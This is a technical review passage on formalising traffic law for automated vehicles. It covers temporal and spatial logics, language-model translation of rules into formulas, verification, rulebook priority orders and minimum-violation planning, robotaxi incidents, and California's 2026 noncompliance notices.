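According to Esterle and colleagues, a formal language must be expressive enough for the legal text, and its formulas must be automatically checkable. Which language meets these requirements depends on the rule.

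Timing is the most common difficulty. Rizaldi and colleagues used linear temporal logic (LTL), so they could not give the overtaking driver a few seconds to return. Metric temporal logic (MTL) allowed Maierhofer and colleagues to write a three-second standstill into their stop-sign rule. In a logic with no operators for time, an engineer has to put the timing inside a predicate such as "has stood still for three seconds". This works, but readers of the formula have to look up the predicate to find out how long the wait is.

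Other rules depend on the layout of the road. Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers not to join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely. In LTL, "safe gap" is a single yes-or-no statement with no internal structure. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) presents a spatial logic that can describe the gap itself. One of its operators places one stretch of road directly ahead of another, so a formula can describe a car, then free road, then a free piece of the junction of at least a given length. The model has no pavements, so it represents a crossing pedestrian as an object that blocks the full width of the road.

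Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata*, combine this logic with timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. A car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" and then "on the junction", and the automaton allows the last step only if there is a safe gap. They leave the size of the gap open because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

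Logic programs, such as those in Prolog, suit rules that consist mainly of conditions and exceptions. A Prolog rule lists the facts that must hold for a conclusion such as "overtaking is prohibited" to follow. But Prolog has no built-in operators for time. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a plain prohibition, with no mention of the change that ends it.

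### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand requires someone who understands both law and logic, and the work has to be repeated when the law changes. Researchers have therefore tried to automate it with large language models. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) describes an early system, and Jian et al. and Zin et al. published newer ones in 2026.

| System | Material | Output | Model | Result |
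|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manas and colleagues (TR2MTL) | 50 rules, mainly from the Vienna Convention and the StVO | MTL formulas | GPT-4 | 72.9% correct |
| Jian and colleagues | 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law, 896 types of scene | Requirements in ordinary language | Qwen3-8B | Word overlap of 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions |
| Zin and colleagues | 20 rules from German court decisions | Prolog rules | GPT-4.1 | 75% correct |

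TR2MTL gives the model two worked examples that break a rule into parts, translate each part and combine the results. It runs every translation five times and takes the most frequent answer. GPT-4 got 72.9 per cent of the rules right when the examples included the intermediate steps and 43.8 per cent when they didn't, or 35 and 21 out of 48 rules (presumably the 50 minus the two examples). It made no grammatical mistakes, and most of its errors were wrong connectives, such as "and" for "or". One rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", where "and" has to be translated as "or" because no car is at both at once. Only the GPT models got this right.

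Jian and colleagues address a different problem, finding the provisions that apply to a given scene. They describe scenes with 227 tags, such as "T-intersection", and use the model to assign tags to each provision. Without training, the model found nearly all the correct tags, but more than four in five of the tags it assigned were wrong. It often added "intersection" to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights. After Jian and colleagues trained a short set of extra inputs for each tag, about three quarters of the assigned tags were correct. The program retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of that provision's tags, so a single wrong tag can still hide a rule that applies.

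The model then turns the retrieved provisions into lists of duties and prohibitions. Jian and colleagues score these from 0 to 1 by how many words they share with answers written by people. Word overlap is a weak test for rules with numbers. "Keep at least 50 metres behind" and "keep at least 100 metres behind" share five of six words, which gives a score of 0.83, higher than the system's average, although one distance is twice the other. Jian and colleagues also measure similarity of meaning, on which the system scored 0.59 and 0.70.

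Zin and colleagues worked with court decisions on a single traffic sign, the solid white line. Their instructions take the model through four stages:

1. It identifies who may or must do what, and under which conditions.
2. It describes the scene, including facts the rule leaves unstated, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
3. It converts the description into predicates.
4. It writes out the Prolog rule with an explanation.

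This produced 15 correct translations out of 20. Translating directly from ordinary English, with 19 examples to learn from, produced 12, and starting from a simplified, more regular English produced 11. With so few rules, a lead of three is weak evidence that the four stages help. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line. They did not connect the narrow lane with the prohibition.

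GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B both date from 2025, and Qwen3-8B is small. Newer and larger models may well make fewer mistakes, so these results are a poor guide to what is possible now.

### Checking a translation

A formula can be grammatical and still differ in meaning from the law. Researchers look for such errors in several ways, and one check may easily catch an error that another misses.

Lawyers can review the plain-language version of a rule. In the overtaking example, an engineer might have read "endanger" as forbidding any effect on the traffic behind, and the legal analysis uses court decisions to correct that reading. But the published plain-language versions contain phrases such as "slightly higher speed" and "a predefined time", so a lawyer who reads only these sentences does not see the values behind them, 20 km/h and three seconds.

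**Equivalence checks** compare two formulas by searching for a drive that satisfies one but not the other. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines them with model checking, which explores every possible behaviour of a simplified model. If one translator writes "roundabout and crossroads" and another writes "or", any drive through a roundabout reveals the difference. The check finds no difference when both translators take "as soon as possible" to mean "at the first safe moment", so it can't show whether that shared reading is correct.

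Model checking can reveal unintended consequences of a formula. Schwammberger and Alves reproduce an LTL version of the British stop-sign rule that puts "always" in front of "stop until there is a safe gap, which lasts until the car enters". In standard LTL, "until" requires the awaited event to happen, and "always" applies the whole requirement again at every later moment. A car that stops, waits, crosses and never enters the junction again would therefore violate the formula. A model checker would find this case quickly. Alves and Schwammberger also plan to use one to find conflicts between rules, such as a red light and a green arrow that permits turning. A model checker would not detect a typing error such as 55.5 instead of 5.55 m/s for "slightly higher speed", since the formula would still be consistent.

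**Test scenes** are short, constructed situations for which people have agreed on the right verdict. Maierhofer and colleagues drew test scenes for each of their junction rules. In one, a car from the right fails to give way to a car on the priority road, and the checker has to report a violation. The simulated overtaking manoeuvre similarly exposed the problem with "as soon as possible". But a scene can reveal an error only if somebody thinks of drawing it, and few people would think of testing the third car from the front of a queue.

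Testing against recorded traffic, which contains situations that nobody planned, would immediately expose a mistake in the printed definition of unnecessary braking in the motorway rules. The definition has the form "*if* the vehicle is slowing down, *then* it is braking abruptly without a reason", but Maierhofer and colleagues seem to have meant "and". An if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the printed version would count every car at a steady speed as braking unnecessarily. About 95 per cent of the recorded vehicles passed this rule, so the program presumably contained the correct version. The same recordings could not show whether the rule on emergency lanes detects violations, because they contained none.

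### Who chooses the numbers

At the accuracy reported so far, about a quarter of machine translations are wrong, and an expert has to read all of them to find the errors. But correcting a draft is usually quicker than writing a formula from scratch, and a program can retranslate hundreds of provisions when the law changes. If better models make fewer errors, writing the formulas may eventually take little effort.

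The experiments mostly avoided the thresholds. The StVO requires drivers to choose a speed at which they always have the vehicle under control. Manas and colleagues manually replaced "under control" with a speed below the maximum limit before giving the rule to the model. This made the rule easy to translate but removed the duty to drive more slowly in fog.

Zin and colleagues left vague words in place, and the model translated them into predicates without numbers, such as "safe_distance". One rule permits overtaking beside a solid line if the driver keeps a "sufficient distance" from others, and another permits crossing the line "only in exceptional cases". The human graders accepted the four-stage translations of both, which is fair because the translations reproduce what the courts wrote. But the rules are codified and not yet concretised, in Rizaldi and colleagues' terms, and a checker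 can't apply them until someone defines "sufficient" and "exceptional".

Zin and colleagues conclude that language models cannot set such thresholds without outside knowledge or instructions from policymakers. The need for outside knowledge may not last, because a model that can search commentaries and court decisions could probably find a figure for "slightly higher speed" and cite its source. That would be better than an unexplained "user-defined" value. Calculation can also help, as in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach*, a study of three British junction rules that uses timed automata to determine thresholds for the vehicle's actions. But where no court or legislator has decided how much interference is acceptable, a model can only propose a number, which would have no more authority than one proposed by an engineer.

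Machine translation therefore removes some of the labour, and the main difficulty left is choosing the thresholds. These are at least easy to separate from the formulas. The motorway and junction papers by Maierhofer and colleagues formalise 14 rules between them, and their parameter tables have 32 entries. A few of these only allow for measurement error, but many determine which driving is lawful. A regulator could review the tables without reading any temporal logic, and changing 5.55 m/s to another value would not alter the formula.

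## Ranking rules that conflict

Even when every rule has specific numerical values, a vehicle can face a situation where it cannot obey all of them. Suppose a lorry stands in the ego vehicle's lane beside a solid line, and its driver needs five minutes to unload. The ego vehicle breaks the duty not to hold up traffic if it waits, and the rule against crossing the line if it drives round the lorry.

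An unranked list of rules can't resolve this conflict. A checker reports a violation whichever option the vehicle takes, and a planner that treats every rule as a strict limit finds no permitted path. The vehicle can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because that is the same as waiting, which is one of the options.

There may be a third option. Suppose the lane is 4 metres wide, the lorry takes up 1.5 metres of it and the ego vehicle is 1.8 metres wide. The ego vehicle can then pass within its lane with 0.7 metres of side clearance, or move 0.3 metres over the line and leave 1 metre. If the rules require 1 metre of side clearance and tolerate a delay of ten seconds, each of the three options breaks exactly one rule, so counting violations does not rank them.

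### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy dealt with such conflicts. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives a path a violation score, which is zero if the path complies and higher the worse the violation. For the parked lorry, the scores might be:

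| Path | Collision risk | Side clearance (metres missing) | Line crossing (metres over) | Delay (seconds beyond ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a rulebook, the planner compares the paths on one rule at a time. It starts with the highest-ranked rule, keeps only the paths with the lowest score, and goes on to the next rule until one path remains. This comparison is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. Adding the scores up instead would require deciding how many seconds of delay a metre over the line is worth.

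Suppose the rules are ranked, from most to least important, as collision risk, side clearance, line crossing and delay. All three paths tie on collision risk. Side clearance then rules out squeezing past, and line crossing rules out crossing the line, so the vehicle waits. If delay and line crossing swap places, delay rules out waiting and the vehicle crosses the line. If side clearance is ranked last, the vehicle squeezes past.

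The same order can also lead to different behaviour as traffic changes, so oncoming traffic needs no special rule. If a car approaches in the opposite lane, crossing the line gets a collision-risk score above zero and is eliminated at the first comparison. Under the second order, the ego vehicle then waits, because side clearance outranks delay, and crosses once the other car has passed.

A priority order may be partial, leaving some pairs of rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. Under such an order, one path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues rank getting past an obstacle above both lane keeping and side clearance, but do not rank those two against each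 other. Leaving the lane and passing with too little clearance are then both better than staying blocked, and neither is better than the other. When they ranked the two rules in planning experiments for a nuTonomy research car, the planned path stayed in the lane if lane keeping came first and crossed the boundary if clearance did.

How a rule scores violations matters most when a violation is unavoidable. If a rule for a 45 km/h limit scores 1 for any speeding, it treats 46 km/h as being as bad as 90 km/h. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a planner that can't prevent the impact still slows the vehicle.

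### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that breaks the rules least, given the scores and the priorities. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) use it in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* only after an ordinary planner has failed to find a path that satisfies every rule. Because following the new path means deliberately breaking a rule, they want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve it first. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

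Halder and colleagues write their rules as formulas in signal temporal logic. The usual margin for such a formula measures the size of a violation but not its duration, so it cannot distinguish a car that leaves its lane and returns from one that stays out. When they scored violations by duration alone, their simulated vehicle drove off the road and did not return to its lane. They therefore combine the size of a violation with how long it will continue.

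The usual way to compute a lexicographic choice is to find the best achievable score on the first rule, hold it fixed, search again for the second rule, and so on. Halder and colleagues replace this series of searches with a single one. They divide each rule's scores into numbered intervals and combine the interval numbers into one total. Their example is a broken-down vehicle in the lane, with three rules in the order collision, progress, lane keeping. The intervals run from 0 to 1, 0 to 6 and 0 to 3, and the total is

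32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping.

Progress and lane keeping together can add at most 27, so a path with a collision always has a higher total than one without.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes, does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
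| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

To find a path with a low total, the program tries random variations of steering and acceleration in 20 rounds, concentrating on the better ones as it goes. It tries 1,000 variations in the first round and 100 in the last. It may not find the best path, because it tries only a limited number.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average, against 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule search, which found no path in 51.3 per cent of scenarios. Where both found a path, the quality was nearly the same. Halder and colleagues wrote both programs, and their rule-by-rule search failed because it discarded every random variation that did not match the scores already fixed. A different implementation might do better. The new planner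 is not quite fast enough for the road yet, because the vehicle in their detailed example replans every 0.2 seconds, about half the time the calculation takes. They have not tested it on a real vehicle.

In that example, the ego vehicle wants to turn left at a busy junction. It moves aside for an ambulance, returns to its lane and plans to cross. An impatient driver then cuts in front, forcing the ego vehicle to brake hard. The planner assumed that other vehicles would keep their current speed, so it could not predict the cut-in. A path predicted to break the rules least may therefore break them badly in actual traffic.

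The 12-rule order also differs from the three-rule order in the example with the broken-down vehicle. It ranks staying in the lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last. The rule about preserving the traffic flow does not apply behind a slow vehicle, so a car waiting behind the parked lorry would break only the lowest-ranked rule. The car would therefore wait the full five minutes, whereas under the three-rule order it would pass.

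### Writing exceptions into the rules

Another approach is to remove the conflict by changing the rules themselves. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where the driver disobeys it. Their main example is a red light with an ambulance behind the car. In shortened form, the rule is

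□ (at-red-light → stopped-before-line ∨ (priority-vehicle-behind ∧ crossed-line)).

A car that crosses the stop line to let the ambulance through satisfies the second alternative, so the checker passes it.

Manas and Paschke also tested a version of the scene in which the car stays behind the line and blocks the ambulance, which they class as a violation. But a car that has stopped before the line satisfies the first alternative, so the formula as printed would accept this version too. The formula allows the car to make way but does not require it to, so that duty needs a separate rule.

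Manas and colleagues give an exception that suits the case of the parked lorry, allowing a car to cross a solid line to get past a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". Someone would have to define caution, perhaps as a minimum distance to oncoming traffic, before a checker could apply the exception.

A car that uses an exception written into the law has acted lawfully, but a car that follows a rulebook's ranking has broken one rule to satisfy another, and a court does not have to accept the manufacturer's ranking. Manas and colleagues point to the defence of necessity, which can justify breaking a rule to prevent greater harm, but a five-minute delay would hardly count as such harm. An engineer should therefore write down the exceptions that the law already recognises and use a ranking only for conflicts that the law leaves open.

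Exceptions alone are unlikely to resolve every conflict. Halder and colleagues call listing every combination of conflicting rules "cumbersome and often intractable". Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals". With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs that might conflict. Censi and colleagues would arrange the rules in about a dozen ranked groups, which would settle every conflict between rules from different groups.

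Exceptions do make recorded drives easier to check, because the checker still needs only the trace and the formula. With a rulebook, it also has to work out what else the vehicle could have done. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a test in which a drive fails if another possible path would have broken only lower-ranked rules. If delay outranks line crossing, a car that waited behind the lorry fails this test, but the checker can establish this only by finding the path across the line. Checking a drive against a rulebook therefore involves much of a planner's work and takes more computation than checking it against a rule with exceptions.

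### Restoring the distance after a cut-in

Keeping the minimum following distance can conflict with the safety of the driver behind. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, where the two-second rule requires a 60-metre gap, and another car cuts in 30 metres ahead at the same speed. A third car follows 10 metres behind the ego vehicle, also at 30 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react. The ego vehicle brakes until the gap ahead is large enough and then holds its speed.

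| Ego vehicle brakes at | Distance restored after | Driver behind has to brake at |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 1.4 s | 9.4 m/s² |
| 4 m/s² | 2.4 s | 3.8 m/s² |
| 1 m/s² | 6.0 s | 0.8 m/s² |

Braking at 9.4 m/s² is close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road, so restoring the distance as fast as possible would probably cause a collision from behind.

In a rulebook, the top rule could be not to make the driver behind brake harder than 3.0 m/s², the limit that UN Regulation No. 157 sets for lane changes. The next rule could be to restore the following distance as soon as possible. The planner would then brake at about 3.3 m/s², the hardest braking that satisfies the first rule, and restore the following distance in 2.7 seconds. If the order of the two rules were reversed, the planner would brake as hard as it could.

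The three-second allowance of Maierhofer and colleagues is an exception clause. Combined with the two-second rule, it lets the ego vehicle brake as gently as 2.9 m/s², which is gentle enough for the driver behind. But the clause has no condition about that driver, so a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² also complies.

The difference grows if the third car is only 5 metres behind. Even the gentlest braking that meets the three-second deadline then forces the third car's driver to brake at 4.0 m/s². Under the rulebook, the ego vehicle brakes at 2.3 m/s² and restores the distance after 3.4 seconds, 0.4 seconds late. To allow this, an exception clause would need a further exception for close followers. That exception would need a time limit, because otherwise the ego vehicle could stay too close to the car ahead for as long as it was being tailgated.

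Engineers can both rank rules and write exemptions into them. Halder and colleagues rank the following distance fifth of 12 rules, and its formula also includes a two-second exemption after another vehicle cuts in.

### Who sets the order

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows why the order of the rules shouldn't be left to manufacturers. They made the planner register two vehicles that seemed to appear suddenly about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. When a single rule scored every collision by its expected speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle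 driving on the wrong side. This order protected the manufacturer from blame but led to a faster impact.

Less dramatic rankings are also open to dispute. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with priority levels. It gives the same priority to staying at least 0.625 metres from a pedestrian or cyclist and staying at least 0.375 metres from a cycle lane, with no stated exception for an empty lane. Many people would not rank these two rules equally.

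Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability, after public debate. A partial order lets a regulator rank the rules on which there is agreement and leave the other rankings to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues proved that a manufacturer can add priorities between unranked rules, or add new rules at the very bottom, without reversing any strict preference between paths implied by the regulator's order. Having to add new rules at the bottom limits what the regulator's rulebook can contain. If it already includes passenger comfort, for example, a country that adds a local traffic law has to rank it below comfort or lose the guarantee.

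A partial order is less useful in the vehicle, which has to take one path even when the rulebook does not rank the candidates. Developers at nuTonomy therefore added priorities until the order was complete.

### Small violations of important rules

Under a strict order, a tiny difference on a high-ranked rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Suppose the estimated collision risk is one in ten million if the ego vehicle waits behind the lorry and two in ten million if it crosses the line. If collision risk ranks highest, the vehicle waits for five minutes, although most people would consider both risks negligible.

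Halder and colleagues use intervals partly to solve this problem. They treat exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h as practically the same, but exceeding it by 10 km/h as much worse. In their example with the broken-down vehicle, the path that got furthest was one of two that did not return to the lane, and it got only slightly further than the other. Exact scores would have ranked it above the other path because of this small difference. With intervals, the two tie on progress, so the one with the less serious lane violation ranks higher.

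This tolerance applies only between paths that both break the rule, because the lowest interval contains only zero. A path that crosses the line by a centimetre still ranks below one that doesn't cross it, however badly the second path breaks lower-ranked rules. An engineer who wants to ignore the centimetre has to build a tolerance into the rule itself.

Giving two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores allows a trade-off between them. If each centimetre over the line counts as much as three seconds of delay, crossing by 30 centimetres counts as much as 90 seconds. The ego vehicle then crosses if the lorry will stay for five minutes but waits if it will leave within one minute, as a sensible driver might. Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation and that people easily misinterpret them. Weights seem reasonable for line crossing and delay,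 where a poor choice does little harm, but much less reasonable for collision risk.

### Priorities that depend on the situation

The right order may also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to put making progress above keeping to its own side of the road. For this reason, it offers its priority orders only as baselines. An engineer can write a separate rulebook for each kind of situation, but must then define when each one applies. If there are many kinds, this is nearly as much work as listing exceptions.

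Developers can also learn priorities from human judgements. Mehdipour and colleagues review research that derives weights from people's choices between pairs of paths. They also review a comparison of a rulebook with learned models on 92 traffic scenarios annotated by members of the public. Censi and colleagues would learn only the rules and priorities that do not concern safety, along with values such as the side clearance. They argue that the car can then adapt to local driving habits without becoming less safe, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules still rank highest.

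This protection applies only to behaviour that the top rules cover. If drivers in a city habitually pass close to parked lorries, a planner that learns from them will accept a small side clearance. A rule against predicted collisions will not prevent this unless the prediction includes the lorry driver opening his door.

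## Judging whether the rules cover good driving

A car that never moves keeps the minimum following distance, runs no red lights and breaks no speed limit, but if it is standing in a traffic lane, it blocks traffic and gets its passengers nowhere. Complying with formal specifications is therefore different from driving well, which means driving as passengers and other road users would want. A high compliance score is evidence of good driving only if the rules cover most of what those people care about. Ranking the rules does not help if an important one is missing, because a planner can only weigh the rules it is given.

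### What written rules leave out

Few rules forbid a driver to wait too long, although many forbid going too early. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour pass a junction at random intervals (one every six seconds on average), and a car on the side road waits for a gap of at least τ seconds. A standard traffic engineering formula gives the average wait as (e<sup>λτ</sup> − 1 − λτ)/λ, where λ is the number of passing vehicles per second.

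| Smallest gap the car accepts | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 s | 4 s |
| 12 s | 26 s |
| 24 s | 5 minutes |
| 36 s | 40 minutes |

A car that waits for a 36-second gap in traffic never fails to give way, but the drivers behind it would soon lose patience. A rule about progress would need a maximum wait that depends on the traffic, because even a skilled driver waits for minutes on a busy enough road.

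Written rules also do little to make a car predictable. Nevada law requires a driver to signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and 300 feet elsewhere. A car that signals for a mile before turning satisfies this rule but misleads other road users at the junctions it passes. The companies Motional and Kontrol each turned the rule into a formula. Motional added a maximum signalling distance from other sources, while Kontrol kept to the text and set no maximum. The added limit probably makes Motional's formula a better description of good driving than Kontrol's, though a less accurate description of this law.

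Needless braking is a more serious case, because under the following-distance rule the driver behind is at fault. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a study in which 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. After several such collisions, federal investigators also examined the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking. If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it, a checker for following distance would report only the second driver. The checker needs a separate rule against braking without a reason, like the German one, to detect the first car's mistake.

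Courtesy is mostly voluntary. A driver who has priority in a stationary queue can let someone out of a side road, but refusing breaks no rule. Reading other people's intentions is hard to put into a rule. A pedestrian at the kerb may be waiting to cross or waiting for a taxi, and the positions and speeds in a trace can be the same in both cases. A predicate such as "wants to cross" would need information about where the pedestrian is looking and how they are standing, and someone would have to decide how much of it is enough.

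Careful driving near children means slowing down before a child appears. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops after 8.5 metres. At 50 km/h, it needs 19 metres to stop and hits the child at 43 km/h. The car complies with the following-distance rule at both speeds because there is no vehicle ahead. RSS also covers blocked views, but someone must first choose where a hidden child might appear and how fast the child might run.

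### Robotaxi failures with and without an exact rule

Some driverless taxis have broken a clear rule, and others have done something unhelpful that no exact rule prohibited. The table sorts recent cases into these two kinds, all involving Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs most American robotaxis.

| Incident | Relevant rule | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal U-turn, San Bruno, 2025 | Ban on the U-turn | Yes |
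| Passing a stopped school bus, Atlanta | Stop while the red lights flash | Nearly |
| Driving into a closed work zone, near Burlingame, November 2026 | Keep out of closed lanes | Yes, once the car recognises the closure |
| Stalling in a blackout, San Francisco, December 2025 | Stop at a dark signal, then go when it is safe | Only the duty to stop |
| Blocking emergency crews, Austin, 2026 | Pull over and stop for emergency vehicles | Partly |
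| Trying to pass a police traffic break, San Francisco, November 2026 | Obey the police | No |

The U-turn is the simplest case. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* reports that the car turned illegally at a traffic light in front of police officers. A checker with a correct map would have reported the same violation. According to a statement quoted in Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, the police could not write a ticket because the car had no human driver. The law therefore defined the illegal manoeuvre exactly but did not specify whom to punish for it.

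The school bus case in Atlanta, which the Los Angeles Times also mentions, is similar to the U-turn. The rule to stay stopped while the bus's lights flash needs almost no interpretation. Parking is similar. Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* reports 83 citations since 2024, 64 of them for stopping in tow-away zones. A better specification would not have prevented these violations, because the rules already existed. The cars either failed to recognise the situation or planned a path that violated the rule.

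The work zones show how persistent such a failure can be. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over this problem in June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo later resumed its freeway service, and on 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. The rule "Do not enter a closed lane" is easy to write in temporal logic, but whether the predicate "closed" holds may depend on a few cones that someone moved an hour ago.

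On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, a total of at least 53 hours. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Californian law requires a driver to stop at a junction whose signals have failed, then permits but does not require the driver to proceed with caution when it is safe. A car that stops and never proceeds has therefore obeyed this rule. The only rule against its behaviour is a vague one about obstructing traffic. That rule has an exception for stops that safe operation requires, which might seem to cover a car that cannot tell whether the junction is safe.

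*What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymos blocked police and ambulance crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to pull over to the edge of the road and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches. On a narrow street, a car can do that and still be in the way. A human driver would reverse into a driveway, mount the kerb or follow a police officer's gestures, none of which the rule describes.

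The traffic break is harder to classify. A patrol car slows all the lanes behind it, and drivers are supposed to understand that they must not pass. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to force it to slow. Drivers have long had a general duty to obey the police, but the officers gave this order by the way they drove, and no exact predicate seems to exist for that.

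California has since written some of the missing rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, explains that emergency officials may now close an area to automated vehicles electronically. Manufacturers must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. One could write this as

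□ (closure-message → ◇<sub>[0,120 s]</sub> outside-area).

This formula requires every car to be outside after two minutes, which a car stuck in a traffic jam cannot achieve. The rule could also mean that the manufacturer only has to send the instruction within two minutes. A checker needs to know which meaning the state intends. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports another rule that penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. That threshold is exact but lenient, since half an hour is a long delay for an ambulance.

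An exact definition can also exclude the failures that prompted it. Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization". The California State Assembly quotes the definition as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either on site or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes and then drives on by itself does not count. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips during the blackout, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have counted either.

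### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, Californian police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" in cases like the one in San Bruno. Officers can issue one only if the automated system was driving. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice identifies at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, or 24 hours if the officer believes that the car put someone in danger of injury.

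These notices carry no set fine, though newspapers have called them tickets. The DMV reviews the incident and decides what the manufacturer has to correct, and it can restrict or suspend the permit if the problem continues. According to the statutory text on FindLaw, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the manufacturer to forward complaints about its own vehicles.

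Phil Ting, the bill's author, expected that enough data would let the DMV track vehicle safety better and adjust permits when necessary, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. Notices can reveal a repeated mistake. If three cars make the same illegal turn at the same junction, the software or the map is probably wrong in the whole fleet, and one correction will fix every car. Changing a comparable pattern among human drivers would take many separate fines.

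Notices are much less useful for measuring how often a fleet breaks the law. Suppose its cars commit 1,000 violations a month and officers catch one in a hundred, so the company receives ten notices. If the police watch robotaxis more closely and catch two in a hundred, it receives twenty, although the cars drive as before. Comparing companies also requires the distance each one has driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes (94 per cent) recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo has by far the largest fleet, so the share alone does not show that its cars are worse than other companies'.

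Officers must also cite a violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance in each notice. They cannot issue one because a vehicle hesitates, waits half a minute too long or fails to let somebody in, unless the behaviour amounts to obstruction. Notices therefore don't measure bad driving that the traffic code omits.

After a notice, the DMV can request better evidence: video, the car's speed and acceleration, and plots of its distance from and speed relative to whatever was in its path. These are nearly all the measurements that a following-distance checker needs, but the DMV would still have to choose a reaction time and braking values. It would also be checking only drives that had already attracted an officer's attention.

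The same regulations contain one measure that works without an officer. Companies testing vehicles must report hard braking, which the state defines as losing at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. A car braking at a steady 5.5 m/s² takes 0.55 seconds to lose 3 m/s, so it must brake for that long before the event counts. At 7 m/s², it loses 3 m/s in 0.43 seconds but must still brake for 0.5 seconds. This definition is close to a formal specification, and it covers a part of predictability that the traffic code leaves out. The definition does not distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag, though the report must name the type of object that triggered the braking. Fleets with a permit for commercial service do not have to report these events.

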